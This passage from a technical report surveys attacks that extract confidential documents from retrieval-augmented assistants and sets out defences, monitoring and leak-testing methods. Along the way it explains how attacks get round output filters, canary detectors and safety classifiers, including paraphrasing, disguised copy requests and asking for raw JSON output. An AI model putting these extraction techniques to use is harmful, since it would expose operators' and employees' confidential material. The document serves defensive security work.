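At four documents per question, an efficiency of 85% corresponds to about 870 consultations, less than 1% of the 112,000 in the collection. An efficiency of 58% on the much smaller Pokémon collection corresponds to nearly half of its entries.

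Wang and colleagues also built a substitute assistant from the answers to 512 questions about Pokémon. With the filter in place during the attack, the substitute answered 41% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Substitutes built with the two older attacks scored 3% or less. But the original assistant scored 94%, so a competitor would have ended up with a much worse product.

Replacing a tenth of the retrieved documents with unrelated ones, as a defense against IKEA, reduced the attack's efficiency on the Pokémon collection from 61% to 13%. It also reduced the assistant's accuracy from 94% to zero, which is a surprisingly large loss for such a small change and one that no operator could accept.

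### When only the exact wording is valuable

An operator might reply that a paraphrase is useless to someone who needs the exact wording. This is a fair reply from a publisher that sells a reference work for its text, since a rival cannot print IKEA's answers as the original. Someone in a contract dispute likewise needs the actual clause. Nobody can reliably reconstruct the original sentences from a paraphrase that shares so little of their wording.

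A filter that removes exact matches can still let through answers that follow the source closely. Liu and colleagues' filter removed every matching eight-word sequence, but raters judged that 25% of the filtered answers (13.8–41.1%) were still close to the source's wording. An answer can follow a passage sentence by sentence and escape such a filter by changing at least one word in every eight. The raters were not making legal judgments, so a publisher would need legal advice on whether such answers infringe its rights.

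Some facts, such as a password, a part number or a dose, also have no useful paraphrase, and these are all shorter than eight words. In tests that combined the filter with a permission check, Liu and colleagues still found copied spans of five tokens in 16–27% of cases.

For other documents, such as the redundancy policy, a paraphrase is enough for an attacker. When Liu and colleagues' attacker asked for a detailed paraphrase, Phi-4-14B disclosed 46.0% of the hidden facts without controls and 38.4% with the filter. The model copied a 20-token span in fewer than 5% of cases even without the filter, so the filter had little to remove. Software could still match 91% of the filtered answers to the right source document. Someone who needs the exact wording could then try to get that document another way, such as by asking a colleague who has access.

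### Redacting personal details

Redaction removes particular details instead of copied passages. Software finds phone numbers and email addresses by their format and uses a trained model to recognise names. It then deletes them or replaces them with placeholders, in either the documents or the finished answer.

How well limiting the answer works depends on the language and the kind of text. Liu and colleagues discuss a system that combined an output filter with a model that screened incoming queries. In English, Chinese and German, it reduced the share of documents that leaked personal details to an attacker from 87.5% to zero. Some leakage remained for queries in Arabic (7.5%) and Swahili (17.5%). Another system replaced sensitive names and details before the model received the text. This reduced the leakage rate from 0.63 to 0.33 for company emails, but only from 0.23 to 0.17 for medical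 consultations.

Even perfect redaction can leave a person identifiable. If an answer describes a complaint against "[name], the only payroll officer in Leeds", colleagues will know who it is. Redacting personal details also does not protect other secrets, such as the rule on doubling redundancy pay.

Removing details from the documents can also make them harder to find. Liu and colleagues report that replacing names and similar details can reduce the share of relevant material a search finds by up to 35%. Redacting only the answer avoids this, but an employee who asks whom to contact about an appeal may receive a placeholder instead of a name.

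Some defenses limit leaks while the model is writing its answer. One goes back and tries different words whenever the text starts to match a protected detail. Against an attacker trained to defeat it, this reduced a leakage score from 1.00 to 0.13. Another adds random noise to the model's choice of words, but at its strictest settings the text becomes incoherent. A third, RAGFort, has one model draft the answer with only restricted access to the source. This roughly halved the share of chunks recovered by CopyBreakRAG and embedding-guided search.

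### Rewriting the documents first

If only the exact wording needs protection, the operator can keep it out of the system by having a language model rewrite each document and letting the assistant search only the new version. An attacker who copies every chunk will then get the rewritten text, which may still contain some phrases from the original.

Qi and colleagues tested a method of this kind called SAGE on Harry Potter and Pokémon texts. It lowered the average similarity in meaning between the retrieved text and the answers to 53.1 out of 100, lower than either the summary instruction or the instruction not to reveal text did. They also tested VAGUE-GATE, which paraphrases only the sensitive parts of the retrieved passages after a question arrives. It protected less because it left most of the surrounding text unchanged.

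Rewriting a whole collection takes time and money. The figures for the two largest collections are estimates.

| Documents | Number | Cost of rewriting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company emails | 517,000 | $6,097 | More than 10 days |
| Medical consultations | 112,000 | $217 | More than 10 days |
| Harry Potter texts | 26,000 | $34 | About 30 hours |
| Pokémon entries | 1,300 | $1.60 | About 2 hours |

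Qi and colleagues conclude that the cost limits the method's use on large collections. The cost matters less to a firm with a few sensitive manuals. The emails were the most expensive to process, at just over one cent each, so even a manual that cost a hundred times as much to process would cost little more than a dollar.

Rewriting a document does not hide its facts, because the new version is meant to preserve the content. A greater concern is that rewriting can introduce errors. If it changes "may double" to "will double", the assistant will misstate the policy to everyone who asks about it. Someone who knows the subject should compare each rewritten document with the original before the assistant uses it.

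### Citations, metadata and tool output

Besides prose, an assistant may return citations that include a document's title, a link or an extract from the passage. Many assistants also use tools, such as a search function or a customer database, whose results can contain fields that the user does not need. A filter that checks only the prose will miss a revealing file name or a passage quoted in a citation.

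*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes such a leak. A team from the security company Quarkslab was testing a customer-support assistant for a client. The assistant refused to answer direct questions about itself, and the team's first 129 attempts failed. When the testers asked for structured data instead of prose, the assistant returned its tool calls, the documents it had retrieved with their metadata, and the output of its safety classifier. It never disclosed its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model.

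The client's system was real but not yet in public use. The published demonstration uses a mock-up with four invented documents, and its server passes the model's output to the user unchanged. The demonstration shows how the leak works but not how common it is.

El Yadini argues that filtering the output is the only reliable fix, because instructions in the system prompt do not check the answer. Output checks are necessary, but an operator can also keep data out of the prompt. If the model needs only the text of a passage, the software can remove the file path, author and internal notes before the model receives it. The server can then build each reply using only a short list of permitted fields.

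Citations are harder to remove because honest users need them to check an answer. A user cannot follow a link to a query-only document, so the assistant could instead give a neutral title and a section number, which would let an employee ask the personnel department about the right rule. The section number would still help an attacker put the extracted passages in order.

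## Recognising extraction across many queries

An operator can also try to recognise an extraction attack while it is under way and stop the account behind it. The attacker sees only answers, but the operator can log every question, the account that sent it, the time, the chunks the system retrieved and their similarity scores.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant who decides an appeal against redundancy. Any worried employee might word it that way, and the system correctly retrieves chunks 3 and 4 of the redundancy procedure. But if the same account received chunks 1 and 2 earlier, it has now received the whole procedure. Software that checks each question separately cannot detect this, however well it analyses language, because only the account's history shows it.

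### Screening the wording

For the 2026 benchmark, Qi and colleagues had a language model decide whether each query was malicious, and the system rejected flagged queries before retrieving anything. This stopped most queries from the five attacks that include a command to copy text, but it did not work against IKEA, whose questions contain no such command.

Wang and colleagues got the same result with three defences at once: an intent classifier, a keyword filter and an added instruction to resist malicious requests. Against these defences, CopyBreakRAG and embedding-guided search extracted nothing from any of three collections. IKEA's efficiency on medical consultations was 88% with the defences and 87% without them. The defences also made answers slightly worse for honest users. On questions about Pokémon, the similarity between the assistant's open answers and the expected ones fell from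 0.67 to 0.57.

RAGCrawler also sends ordinary questions, and an intent detector flagged only 1.07% of them. Yao and colleagues explain that the malicious pattern lies in the whole sequence of queries rather than in any single one.

A detector may also rewrite a suspicious query instead of blocking it. *LeakDojo* (2026), a framework for testing leaks from RAG systems, includes this option. But rewriting can help the attacker. When Yao and colleagues had a model rewrite every query to clarify its intent, CopyBreakRAG's average coverage of four collections rose from 15% to 58%, and RAGCrawler's from 69% to 74%. The rewriting removed the suspicious commands from CopyBreakRAG's queries and made the searches more productive. The coverage figures do not measure whether CopyBreakRAG also obtained the documents' exact wording.

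Screening for explicit requests to copy text is still worthwhile when a document's exact wording needs protection, because attacks that make such requests reproduce text most accurately.

### Why a general safety classifier fits poorly

An operator might already have a safety classifier and hope that it will stop extraction too. Coşğun and colleagues tested this with Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta that sorts unsafe text into 14 hazard categories. It checked each full prompt, including the retrieved passages, and then each answer. If it found either unsafe, the user received a fixed refusal. The table shows the results for SNAPRAG, an extraction attack that makes its queries by altering recovered text.

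| Documents | Queries blocked | Recovered without the classifier | Recovered with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical passages | 16.7% | 69.7% | 58.0% |
| Wikipedia passages | 40.8% | 68.5% | 50.7% |
| Passages on mixed subjects | 10.8% | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| Research on COVID-19 | 6.7% | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| Scientific documents | 1.2% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

All of these queries asked for copies of the text, but the share blocked ranged from about one in 80 to two in five. The content of the documents probably explains much of the difference. On the biomedical passages, 80% of the unsafe verdicts were for "specialized advice", a category that covers medical advice. On the Wikipedia passages, half were for hate, perhaps because the articles cover historical conflicts and protected groups.

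Across all five tests, Llama Guard 3 assigned only 270 of 8,000 queries to privacy or intellectual property, the categories closest to extraction. It mostly reacted to the subject of the text, so it could also block an honest question about the same subject. Coşğun and colleagues did not measure how often that happened.

Retrieved text can also make a classifier miss requests it would otherwise catch. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding such text changed input classifiers' decisions in 10.9% of cases on average. In most of these cases, the classifier missed something harmful that it had flagged without the added text. Operators who use a safety classifier should therefore test it on complete prompts, including the retrieved text.

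### Screening by retrieval scores

A detector can ignore the wording and examine how the retrieved chunks scored. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-CT*, do this to protect personal data. They assume that an honest question matches several related records about equally well, while an attack on personal data singles out one. For each query, RAG-CT calculates

anomaly score = α × (1 − spread) + β × margin

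The spread is close to 1 when the retrieved chunks have similar scores and falls when one scores much higher than the rest. The margin is the gap between the best score and the second best, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The operator chooses the weights α and β, and the system blocks queries that score 0.5 or more.

Without a defence, between 69% and 93% of the attack prompts on a store of medical consultations extracted at least one personal detail, depending on the attack. With RAG-CT, at most 8% did. But the anchor method still obtained 50 to 67 distinct chunks with 100 prompts, so the defence protected personal details better than it protected text.

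The paper gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because many honest questions have one right answer and could look like attacks. For example, "How long do I have to appeal?" should match chunk 3 far better than any other chunk. The spread may not help much to tell such questions from attacks. It is 0.996 for the scores in this report's first example (0.81, 0.66 and 0.58), so the result depends almost entirely on the margin unless α is very large. An attacker who asks broad questions would also produce the pattern that RAG-CT treats as honest.

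### Markers hidden in the retrieved text

CanaryRAG looks for signs that the model is copying. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, took the idea from software security, where a program places a known value, called a canary, next to protected memory and stops if the value changes. Their system, published in April 2026, works as follows:

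1. After the search, software inserts random strings into the retrieved chunks, usually at the start of sentences. These canaries mean nothing, so a model answering an ordinary question has no reason to repeat them.
2. The model answers the user's question. Software holds back a short stretch of the answer at a time, checks it for canaries and stops the answer if it finds one.
3. Meanwhile, a small second model receives the same question together with an instruction to copy one of the chunks, canaries included. The user never sees this output.
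4. If the second model leaves out more than a set number of canaries, usually one, the system also raises an alarm.

The second model is meant to catch attackers who know about the canaries. If an attacker words a query to suppress or disguise the canaries in the answer, that wording also reaches the second model and tends to stop it from copying the canaries as instructed.

Xie and colleagues tested CanaryRAG on three systems of 500 chunks each. The attacker knew the subject and had up to 1,500 attempts, and the system never suspended the account. These are the chunk recovery rates:

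| Documents | Attack | No defence | Summarised passages | RAGFort | CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical consultations | Anchor method | 97.4% | 76.0% | 50.2% | 1.6% |
| Medical consultations | CopyBreakRAG | 73.4% | 65.4% | 37.8% | 2.4% |
| Wikipedia passages | Anchor method | 78.4% | 67.0% | 42.4% | 5.4% |
| Wikipedia passages | CopyBreakRAG | 49.6% | 10.4% | 37.0% | 8.8% |
| Biomedical passages | Anchor method | 71.0% | 43.0% | 53.8% | 0.4% |
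| Biomedical passages | CopyBreakRAG | 63.4% | 29.4% | 38.0% | 0.2% |

The defence wrongly flagged 0.08% to 0.15% of legitimate questions and hardly changed the quality of the answers. The system used about 1.9 times as much computation as an undefended one, but users waited no longer because the two models ran at the same time.

The next table gives the share of attack queries that CanaryRAG detected, with and without the second model.

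| Attack | Without the second model | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker unaware of the canaries | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Attacker tries to suppress them | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Attacker tries to disguise them | 23.4% | 95.6% |

The second model is therefore essential against an informed attacker. Even with it, about one suppressed query in 17 went undetected. If the attacker can tell which wording worked and reuse it, the detection rate for later queries could be much lower.

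Xie and colleagues argue that paraphrase is not a serious route to extraction, because it loses detail and order that no later processing can restore, and because the attacker cannot tell a faithful summary from an invented one. They say their aim is to prevent large-scale reconstruction, not to keep individual facts private, and that highly confidential material should not be in a RAG system at all.

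This position suits a publisher protecting wording, but not a firm protecting facts. Some of the informed attacks did ask for paraphrases, but Xie and colleagues did not test IKEA or RAGCrawler. An ordinary answer to an ordinary question contains no canaries, and the question should not disturb the second model, so CanaryRAG would probably flag IKEA's questions about as rarely as those from honest users.

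### Detectors that remember earlier questions

Researchers have tested detectors that remember earlier queries mainly against attackers who split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, rather than against document extraction. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a detector that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts. When a new query arrives, a language model reads the saved prompts and labels the user harmful or benign. This worked better than judging each prompt separately, and it still had some success when the attacker added many innocent questions as a distraction.

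A detector that stores each account's queries separately fails if the attacker changes accounts. *TwinGate* (2026) therefore looks for related fragments across traffic that the operator cannot trace to individual users, and it outperformed detectors with and without a memory of past queries. But Sun and colleagues showed that an operator cannot tell from similar requests alone whether the people sending them are cooperating. For example, after a firm announces redundancies, 50 employees may independently ask about appeals in the same week.

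These detectors also depend on some individual queries looking suspicious. Parts of a request about weapons may still concern chemistry or explosives, but questions about a redundancy procedure concern only redundancy. Even the most suspicious questions from an IKEA attack might contain nothing that a reviewer would object to. Yao and colleagues consider analysing query history in RAG systems promising, but they did not test this.

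### Monitoring by coverage

An attack makes progress only when the system retrieves new text, however the attacker words the questions. An operator can therefore monitor coverage, the share of each document's chunks that an account has received. The operator can use the same record for a disclosure budget, but monitoring can also consider how quickly and in what order the account received the chunks.

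Suppose a system returns three chunks per question, and both the four-chunk redundancy procedure and the 39-chunk manual from the previous examples are query-only. The table compares three invented accounts. The last row shows how many times a new chunk came directly before or after, in the document, one the account already had.

| | Employee facing redundancy | Engineer | Extraction account |
|---|---|---|---|
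| Document | Redundancy procedure | Manual | Manual |
| Questions | 6 in two weeks | 150 in a year | 30 in an afternoon |
| Distinct chunks received | 4 of 4 | 31 of 39 | 33 of 39 |
| Coverage | 100% | 79% | 85% |
| New chunks per question | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| New chunks next to an earlier one | 3 of 3 | 18 of 30 | 29 of 32 |

An alarm based on percentage coverage alone would flag the wrong person, because the employee has the highest percentage. The employee received only four chunks, so an operator can avoid this mistake by setting the alarm at a number of chunks instead.

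The engineer and the extraction account received similar amounts of the manual, but at very different speeds and in different orders. If someone received 31 of the 39 chunks in random order, about 18 of the 30 chunks after the first would be next to one already received, simply because the gaps fill up. The engineer's figure is no higher than that. The extraction account's figure is 29 of 32, compared with about 20 expected by chance, which suggests that it was following the text.

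A simple rule would raise an alarm when an account receives 20 distinct chunks of one document within a week. The extraction account would reach that number after about 18 questions, while the engineer would probably stay well below it. An attacker who took 19 chunks a week could avoid the alarm and still finish the manual early in the third week. A limit over a longer period would catch this attacker, but it could also flag the engineer.

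Attacks on a whole knowledge base may take only a chunk or two from each document, so the operator also needs to count distinct documents. At SNAPRAG's early rate of about 2.4 documents per query in the test on scientific documents, an alarm set at 100 documents would go off after about 42 queries. Counting documents would also apply to IKEA and RAGCrawler, since an attack that wastes few queries reaches the limit sooner.

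No such rule can protect the redundancy procedure, because an attacker who wants its four chunks can ask the same six questions as the honest employee and leave an identical log.

The log is also sensitive because it shows which employees have been asking about redundancy. The operator can store the positions of chunks instead of their text, restrict who can read the log, and delete the questions sooner than the counts.

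### How false alarms outnumber attackers

Suppose that a service has 10,000 honest users and five attackers. Each month, its monitoring flags all five attackers and 1% of the honest users. That makes 105 alarms, of which 100 are false. In general,

share of alarms that are real = attackers flagged ÷ (attackers flagged + honest users flagged)

Here, 5 of the 105 flagged users are attackers, or 4.8%. A flagged user is therefore about 95% likely to be honest, even though the detector correctly clears 99% of honest users and flags every attacker. If each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing the month's alarms takes about 26 hours.

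| False-alarm rate per user | Honest users flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 83% |

A false-alarm rate per question flags more honest users than the same rate per user, because most users ask many questions. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of questions and its errors are independent, 63% of honest users who ask 100 questions will be flagged at least once. An operator comparing products therefore needs to know which rate each vendor is quoting.

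Xie and colleagues suggest suspending a user only after a set number of flags within a certain number of queries, which reduces wrongful suspensions. At CanaryRAG's highest false-alarm rate of 0.15% per question, 10,000 honest users asking 20 questions each would produce about 300 false flags. An operator that suspended only users with at least three flags would expect to suspend fewer than one of these honest users, or about ten if the false-alarm rate were 1%.

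These calculations assume that false alarms fall on users at random. They may instead fall repeatedly on the same people, such as a contracts manager who often asks for the exact wording of a clause. Three flags would then be weaker evidence than calculated. An operator can check this by running the detector silently for a few weeks and counting how many flags each ordinary user collects.

### What to do after an alarm

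Most users flagged by a coverage alarm may be honest, so the automatic response should be mild and easy to reverse. The system could withhold new chunks of the document, as it would if a disclosure budget had run out, until a person has reviewed the case. If a canary is detected in an answer, stopping that answer at once is justified because copying has already begun.

A reviewer can then examine the order and timing of the chunks, check whether other accounts have been filling the same gaps in the document, and ask the user what the questions were for. If the evidence points to extraction, the operator can suspend the account, revoke its open sessions and preserve the log. An attacker may learn from a visible block which queries to avoid, so it is better not to tell the user which rule triggered the alert.

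The log shows the document's owner which chunks reached the model for that account, and saved answers show how much of them the user saw. The firm can then change any password in that text, and can at least prepare for the other side to know any negotiating terms it included.

An account that sets off the alarm at the 20-chunk limit may already have 52% to 68% of the manual, depending on how far the chunks overlap, and the system cannot take that text back. A lower limit would reduce the loss but flag more honest users.

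## Testing a system before and after release

A system can have every control described so far and still leak, for instance because one copy of a document has lost its label. The operator has to check for leaks by attacking the system as a dishonest user would, and published results are a poor substitute for that test.

### Why published tests can mislead

Liu and colleagues searched for papers on RAG defences up to July 2026 and examined the 118 that met their criteria. Of these, 108 (92%) reported that the defence improved protection, nine reported mixed results, and one reported worse protection.

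Most of the defences faced an easy test because the attacker could not adapt. Of the 118 papers, 25 allowed the attacker no queries, 51 allowed a single query and 31 used a fixed series. Only the other 11 tested an attacker who adapts, and only 16 of the 118 modelled an authorised user. A subscriber who copies a licensed database is authorised and can adapt, so at most 11 papers tested a defence against such a person.

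Defences did less well when researchers checked the answers for copied wording or personal details. Of the 14 papers that used this as their main measure, ten (71%) reported a clear improvement, compared with 94–96% of the papers on access control, on detecting the use of a collection, and on attempts to corrupt answers.

Researchers almost always tested their own defences, and 72 papers gave single figures with no measure of uncertainty. The most common test documents were public question-and-answer collections, which contain little confidential text. A low leakage figure may therefore be due more to the documents than to the defence.

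The type of defence is also a poor predictor of what a paper measured. Liu and colleagues correctly predicted the measure from the type 53% of the time, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common measure. An operator who reads that a product "blocks 95% of attacks" therefore needs to ask what counted as an attack and as blocking it.

### Stating the claim

"The assistant is secure" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies who must not obtain what, in which form, and with how many queries and accounts. A firm might make these two claims:

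- A warehouse worker cannot learn any fact from the managers' policies, or find out that a particular policy exists, however many questions the worker asks.
- An employee with one account, who may query a manual but not open it, cannot obtain more than a fifth of its wording in a month.

The first claim fails if a single fact leaks, while the second allows some copying. Claims are often less precise than these two. Bodea and colleagues found that few papers on leakage from RAG systems state which form of leakage they address.

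Cooperating users can combine the answers they receive, so the number of accounts matters. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* proposes an audit in which a pass applies only to groups up to a stated size. The audit covers only retrieval, so a system could pass and still reveal too much in its answers.

### Planting documents and creating accounts

Next, the tester writes documents that resemble the firm's own in length and style but contain invented facts. One might include a relocation payment of £3,417 for staff at a fictional depot. If that figure appears in an answer, it almost certainly came from the document, and a simple text search can find it.

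Real documents make leaks harder to recognise. Xie and colleagues note that legitimate answers also draw on retrieved chunks, so no clear line separates them from leaks. A model may also state a real fact without retrieving it. In a test by Liu and colleagues, four models given no documents still gave 23% to 33% of the content of the expected answers. An appeal deadline of five days would therefore be a poor planted fact, because a model could produce it without retrieving the document.

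Each document needs unique facts in several chunks. At least one of these facts should be in restricted text next to a permission boundary, where overlap between chunks could expose it.

The tester then creates three accounts:

- The account with no permission should receive nothing from the restricted documents.
- The account with partial permission may read some passages but not their neighbours, so it can reveal mistakes in chunking and labelling.
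- The account with full permission may query everything, which also makes it the right account for testing query-only documents.

The full account also shows whether the test works. If that account cannot obtain the £3,417 either, the system may never have indexed the document, and a blank result from the other accounts would prove nothing. The tester should also run each attack with the defences switched off first, because an attack that fails on an unprotected system cannot show that a defence works.

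The extraction test is safest to run on a copy of the system with the same settings, because invented rules in the live store could mislead staff. In the live system, the operator can keep a few planted documents that only test accounts may read.

### Testing every route to the text

A permission check may work for ordinary answers but fail for citations or cached replies, so testers should try every way that text can reach a user.

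| Route | Test |
|---|---|
| Answers | Each account asks for every planted fact in several ways |
| Citations and links | The account with no permission tries to open every document cited to the full account |
| Cached answers | The full account asks a question, and the account with no permission then sends the same one |
| Saved notes | The full account discusses a planted fact, and another account asks about it in a new conversation |
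| Linked documents | The tester links an open document to a restricted one and asks about the open one |
| Neighbouring or parent chunks | The partial account asks about an open sentence beside a restricted one |
| Tool results | The tester compares every field in the reply with the list of permitted fields |

The tester should also read the prompts the system sends to the model. If a prompt contains restricted text, the permission check has failed, even when the model leaves that text out of its answer.

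To test whether the system reveals that a document exists, the tester can plant a document, then use an account without permission to read it to ask about that document and a similar one that is not in the store. If the replies are noticeably different, a user without permission can tell which document is real.

### Using the full allowance

For query-only documents, the tester should use as many queries as a real user could send. In one test in *LeakDojo*, Di Maio and colleagues' anchor method reached 30% coverage after 500 queries, 47% after 1,000 and 84% after 6,000. A test that ended after 500 queries would have missed almost two-thirds of what the attack had covered after 6,000.

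The tester also needs to know what the defences are and try to get round them. *LeakDojo* tested a filter that screens queries for requests to copy text. Against six known attacks, the filter held leakage to 2% or less of the maximum the queries could have extracted. When the researchers disguised the requests, leakage rose to between 11% and 60%, depending on the attack and the disguise. Adding a filter on the answers reduced this to between 3% and 30%.

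A tester should run each attack more than once. *LeakDojo* reports that leakage from the anchor method ranged from 39% to 57% of the maximum across five settings of the model's randomness. Leakage did not rise or fall steadily with the setting, so much of the difference may be chance. The tester should also vary the command part of the queries, since Qi and colleagues found that models refuse some commands far more often than others.

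### Scoring the results

The tester needs separate scores for exact wording, facts and document identity. Software can score wording by comparing the answers with the planted chunks, and facts by searching the answers for the invented details. A person should also check a sample of answers for disclosed facts, because the automatic count by Liu and colleagues missed about half of the disclosures that people noticed.

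To measure whether an answer reveals which document it came from, a reviewer can read the answer and try to pick the source from a list of similar documents. The reviewer should first try with only the question, because that may be enough to identify the source. In one check by Liu and colleagues, software identified 97.5% of the Wikipedia sources from the questions alone.

Suppose that a firm plants 20 query-only documents of ten chunks each, with five unique facts per document. Its standard is that one account must not recover more than 10% of the chunks in nearly original wording. The tester sends 100 queries a day for five days, which is the full allowance, and gets these results:

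| Planted documents | Chunks copied | Facts obtained | Documents identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure plan (1) | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 1 |
| Personnel policies (4) | 2 of 40 | 9 of 20 | 3 of 4 |
| Product manuals (15) | 3 of 150 | 12 of 75 | 5 of 15 |
| **All 20** | **15 of 200 (7.5%)** | **26 of 100** | **9 of 20** |

The system passes because 7.5% is below the limit, even though the tester has recovered the whole closure plan, probably the most damaging document in the set. The average does not show this because the plan holds only 5% of the chunks. The firm should therefore set a limit for each document and report the worst result as well as the average.

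The personnel policies would pass a limit of 10% per document only if the two copied chunks came from different policies. Even then, the tester obtained nearly half of the policies' facts, which a score based only on wording would not have shown.

The firm finds that the closure plan had lost the label that marks it for protection by the output filter. After the firm restores the label, the tester repeats the attack and copies one chunk of the plan instead of ten, but still obtains three of the plan's five facts. The filter now works as designed, but it was designed to stop copying, not to keep facts secret. If the facts must stay secret, the firm has to exclude the plan from ordinary employees' searches.

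A test should deliberately include documents with missing labels. Liu and colleagues simulated a system that was missing 12.5% of its labels and treated unlabelled documents as open. Long passages leaked from between 9.4% and 12.5% of the documents the user had no right to read, depending on the model. When the system withheld unlabelled documents instead, nothing leaked from the restricted documents, but the scores for ordinary answers fell slightly.

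### What a zero proves

A test that finds no leaks does not show that the leak rate is zero. If each query has a chance p of causing a leak, and the queries are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in n queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a test would come back clean less than 5% of the time.

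| Clean queries | Upper bound, 3 ÷ n | Exact upper bound | Leaks this allows in 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 18.1% | 1,810 |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 295 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 10 |

Budigi and Sirigiri found no leaks in 1,000 queries when permissions were checked inside the database query. That result is therefore compatible with a leak rate of up to 0.3%, which is higher than the 0.2% they measured for their other design, so the counts alone do not show which design leaks less.

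The bound also assumes that the queries are independent. If a tester sends 20 questions in 50 wordings each, a permission check will probably treat all the wordings of a question alike. The test may then provide little more evidence than 20 independent queries, for which the bound is about 14%.

Even if only 0.3% of queries cause a leak, that can be enough for an attacker. Someone who tried 1,000 queries at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked, and could then use similar ones.

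The bound does not apply to an attacker who adapts, because such an attacker does not choose queries at random. In the three-query attack by Liu and colleagues, most of the facts leaked only on the third query, so a tester who tried only first queries would have missed those leaks even after a thousand attempts. The tester can instead count each complete attack as one trial, but 20 attacks without a leak would still leave a bound of about 14%, which would apply only to attackers who work the same way as the tester.

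### Why a proof is stronger than a sample

A permission check in the database can satisfy a rule that does not depend on the question. For every user u and every query q,

chunks returned(u, q) ⊆ chunks permitted(u)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. A proof that the software always follows this rule would cover every possible query, including those of an attacker who adapts, whereas testing a sample of queries covers only the ones the tester thought of.

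A proof may apply to a model of the software instead of the software itself. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) discusses Cedar, a language for access policies. Cedar's developers checked a mathematical model of the policies with the proof system Lean, then compared the model with the working program on random test cases. The paper's method generates the program from the specification and proves that the two match, so it doesn't rely on random tests to compare them.

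The proof is useful only if no request can bypass the check. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), software can verify this for a simplified model of an AI agent's workflow. Limiting what someone can infer by combining several results is much harder. Software can track which sources contributed to an answer, but not what the answer reveals about them.

A proof also depends on correct inputs. *Agenra* (2026), an authorisation system for AI agents, runs functions whose properties its developers proved in advance. Its guarantees still depend on the declared sources of data and the people who approve requests. In a RAG system, a proved check would return the closure plan to everyone if the plan were wrongly labelled public. The operator therefore has to test the labels, the user's identity and the routes.

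Few firms will write their own proofs, but they can get much of the benefit by using a rule built into the database and confirming that every function that returns text applies it. A disclosure budget can offer a similar guarantee, because a cap of eight chunks holds whatever the user asks. There is no such guarantee for how much a paraphrase reveals, so the operator has to test that by attacking the system.

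### When to test again

A result applies only to the system as it was when tested. These changes call for a new test:

| Change | What can go wrong | How it shows in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Re-indexing | Labels disappear, chunks cross a permission boundary, or budgets reset | The partial account gets a restricted fact, or an account with no budget left gets new chunks |
| New language model | The model copies more readily or ignores an instruction | The system retrieves the same chunks, but answers contain more of their wording |
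| New embedding model | The old similarity threshold no longer fits | Attacks retrieve more planted chunks, or honest questions find nothing |
| Query rewriting | The system improves an attacker's poor queries | Each query retrieves more new chunks |
| Larger k | Each query retrieves more text | The tester completes a document in fewer queries |
| Revoked permission | Old labels, cached answers or notes remain | The account still gets a fact it may no longer read |
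| New tool or data source | The new route lacks a permission check | Restricted text appears in a tool result or citation |
| Larger query allowance or easier registration | Attackers can collect more text | The same attack recovers more with the extra queries or accounts |

Changing a system's language model can weaken one attack and strengthen another. On a collection of company emails, *LeakDojo* found that the anchor method extracted 88.3% of the possible maximum with Gemini 3 Flash but only 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3, while CopyBreakRAG extracted 44.4% with Gemini 3 Flash and 64.4% with DeepSeek-V3. An operator who switched from Gemini to DeepSeek and repeated only the anchor attack would wrongly conclude that the system had become much safer.

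To find out which part of the system changed, the tester can use an approximation from *LeakDojo*:

leakage ≈ retrieval coverage × share of queries that make the model copy

For the anchor method, switching to DeepSeek-V3 reduced the first factor only from 88% to 75%, but it reduced the second from 100% to 12%. The attack still reached almost as much text as before, but the model rarely repeated it. A different command might get the model to repeat the text again.

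Raising k, the number of chunks retrieved per query, from three to five lets 100 queries retrieve up to 500 chunks instead of 300, so a query limit that was adequate before may now be too high.

Testing needs to measure how quickly a revoked permission takes effect. The tester can withdraw a test account's access to a planted document, then ask for a fact from it every few minutes until the system stops providing that fact. The delay shows how long a dismissed employee could keep querying the document.

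After release, software can repeat the permission tests every night and search all answers for facts from the documents planted in the live system. No real user has permission to read those documents, so if one of their facts appears in an answer to a real user, a permission check has failed.
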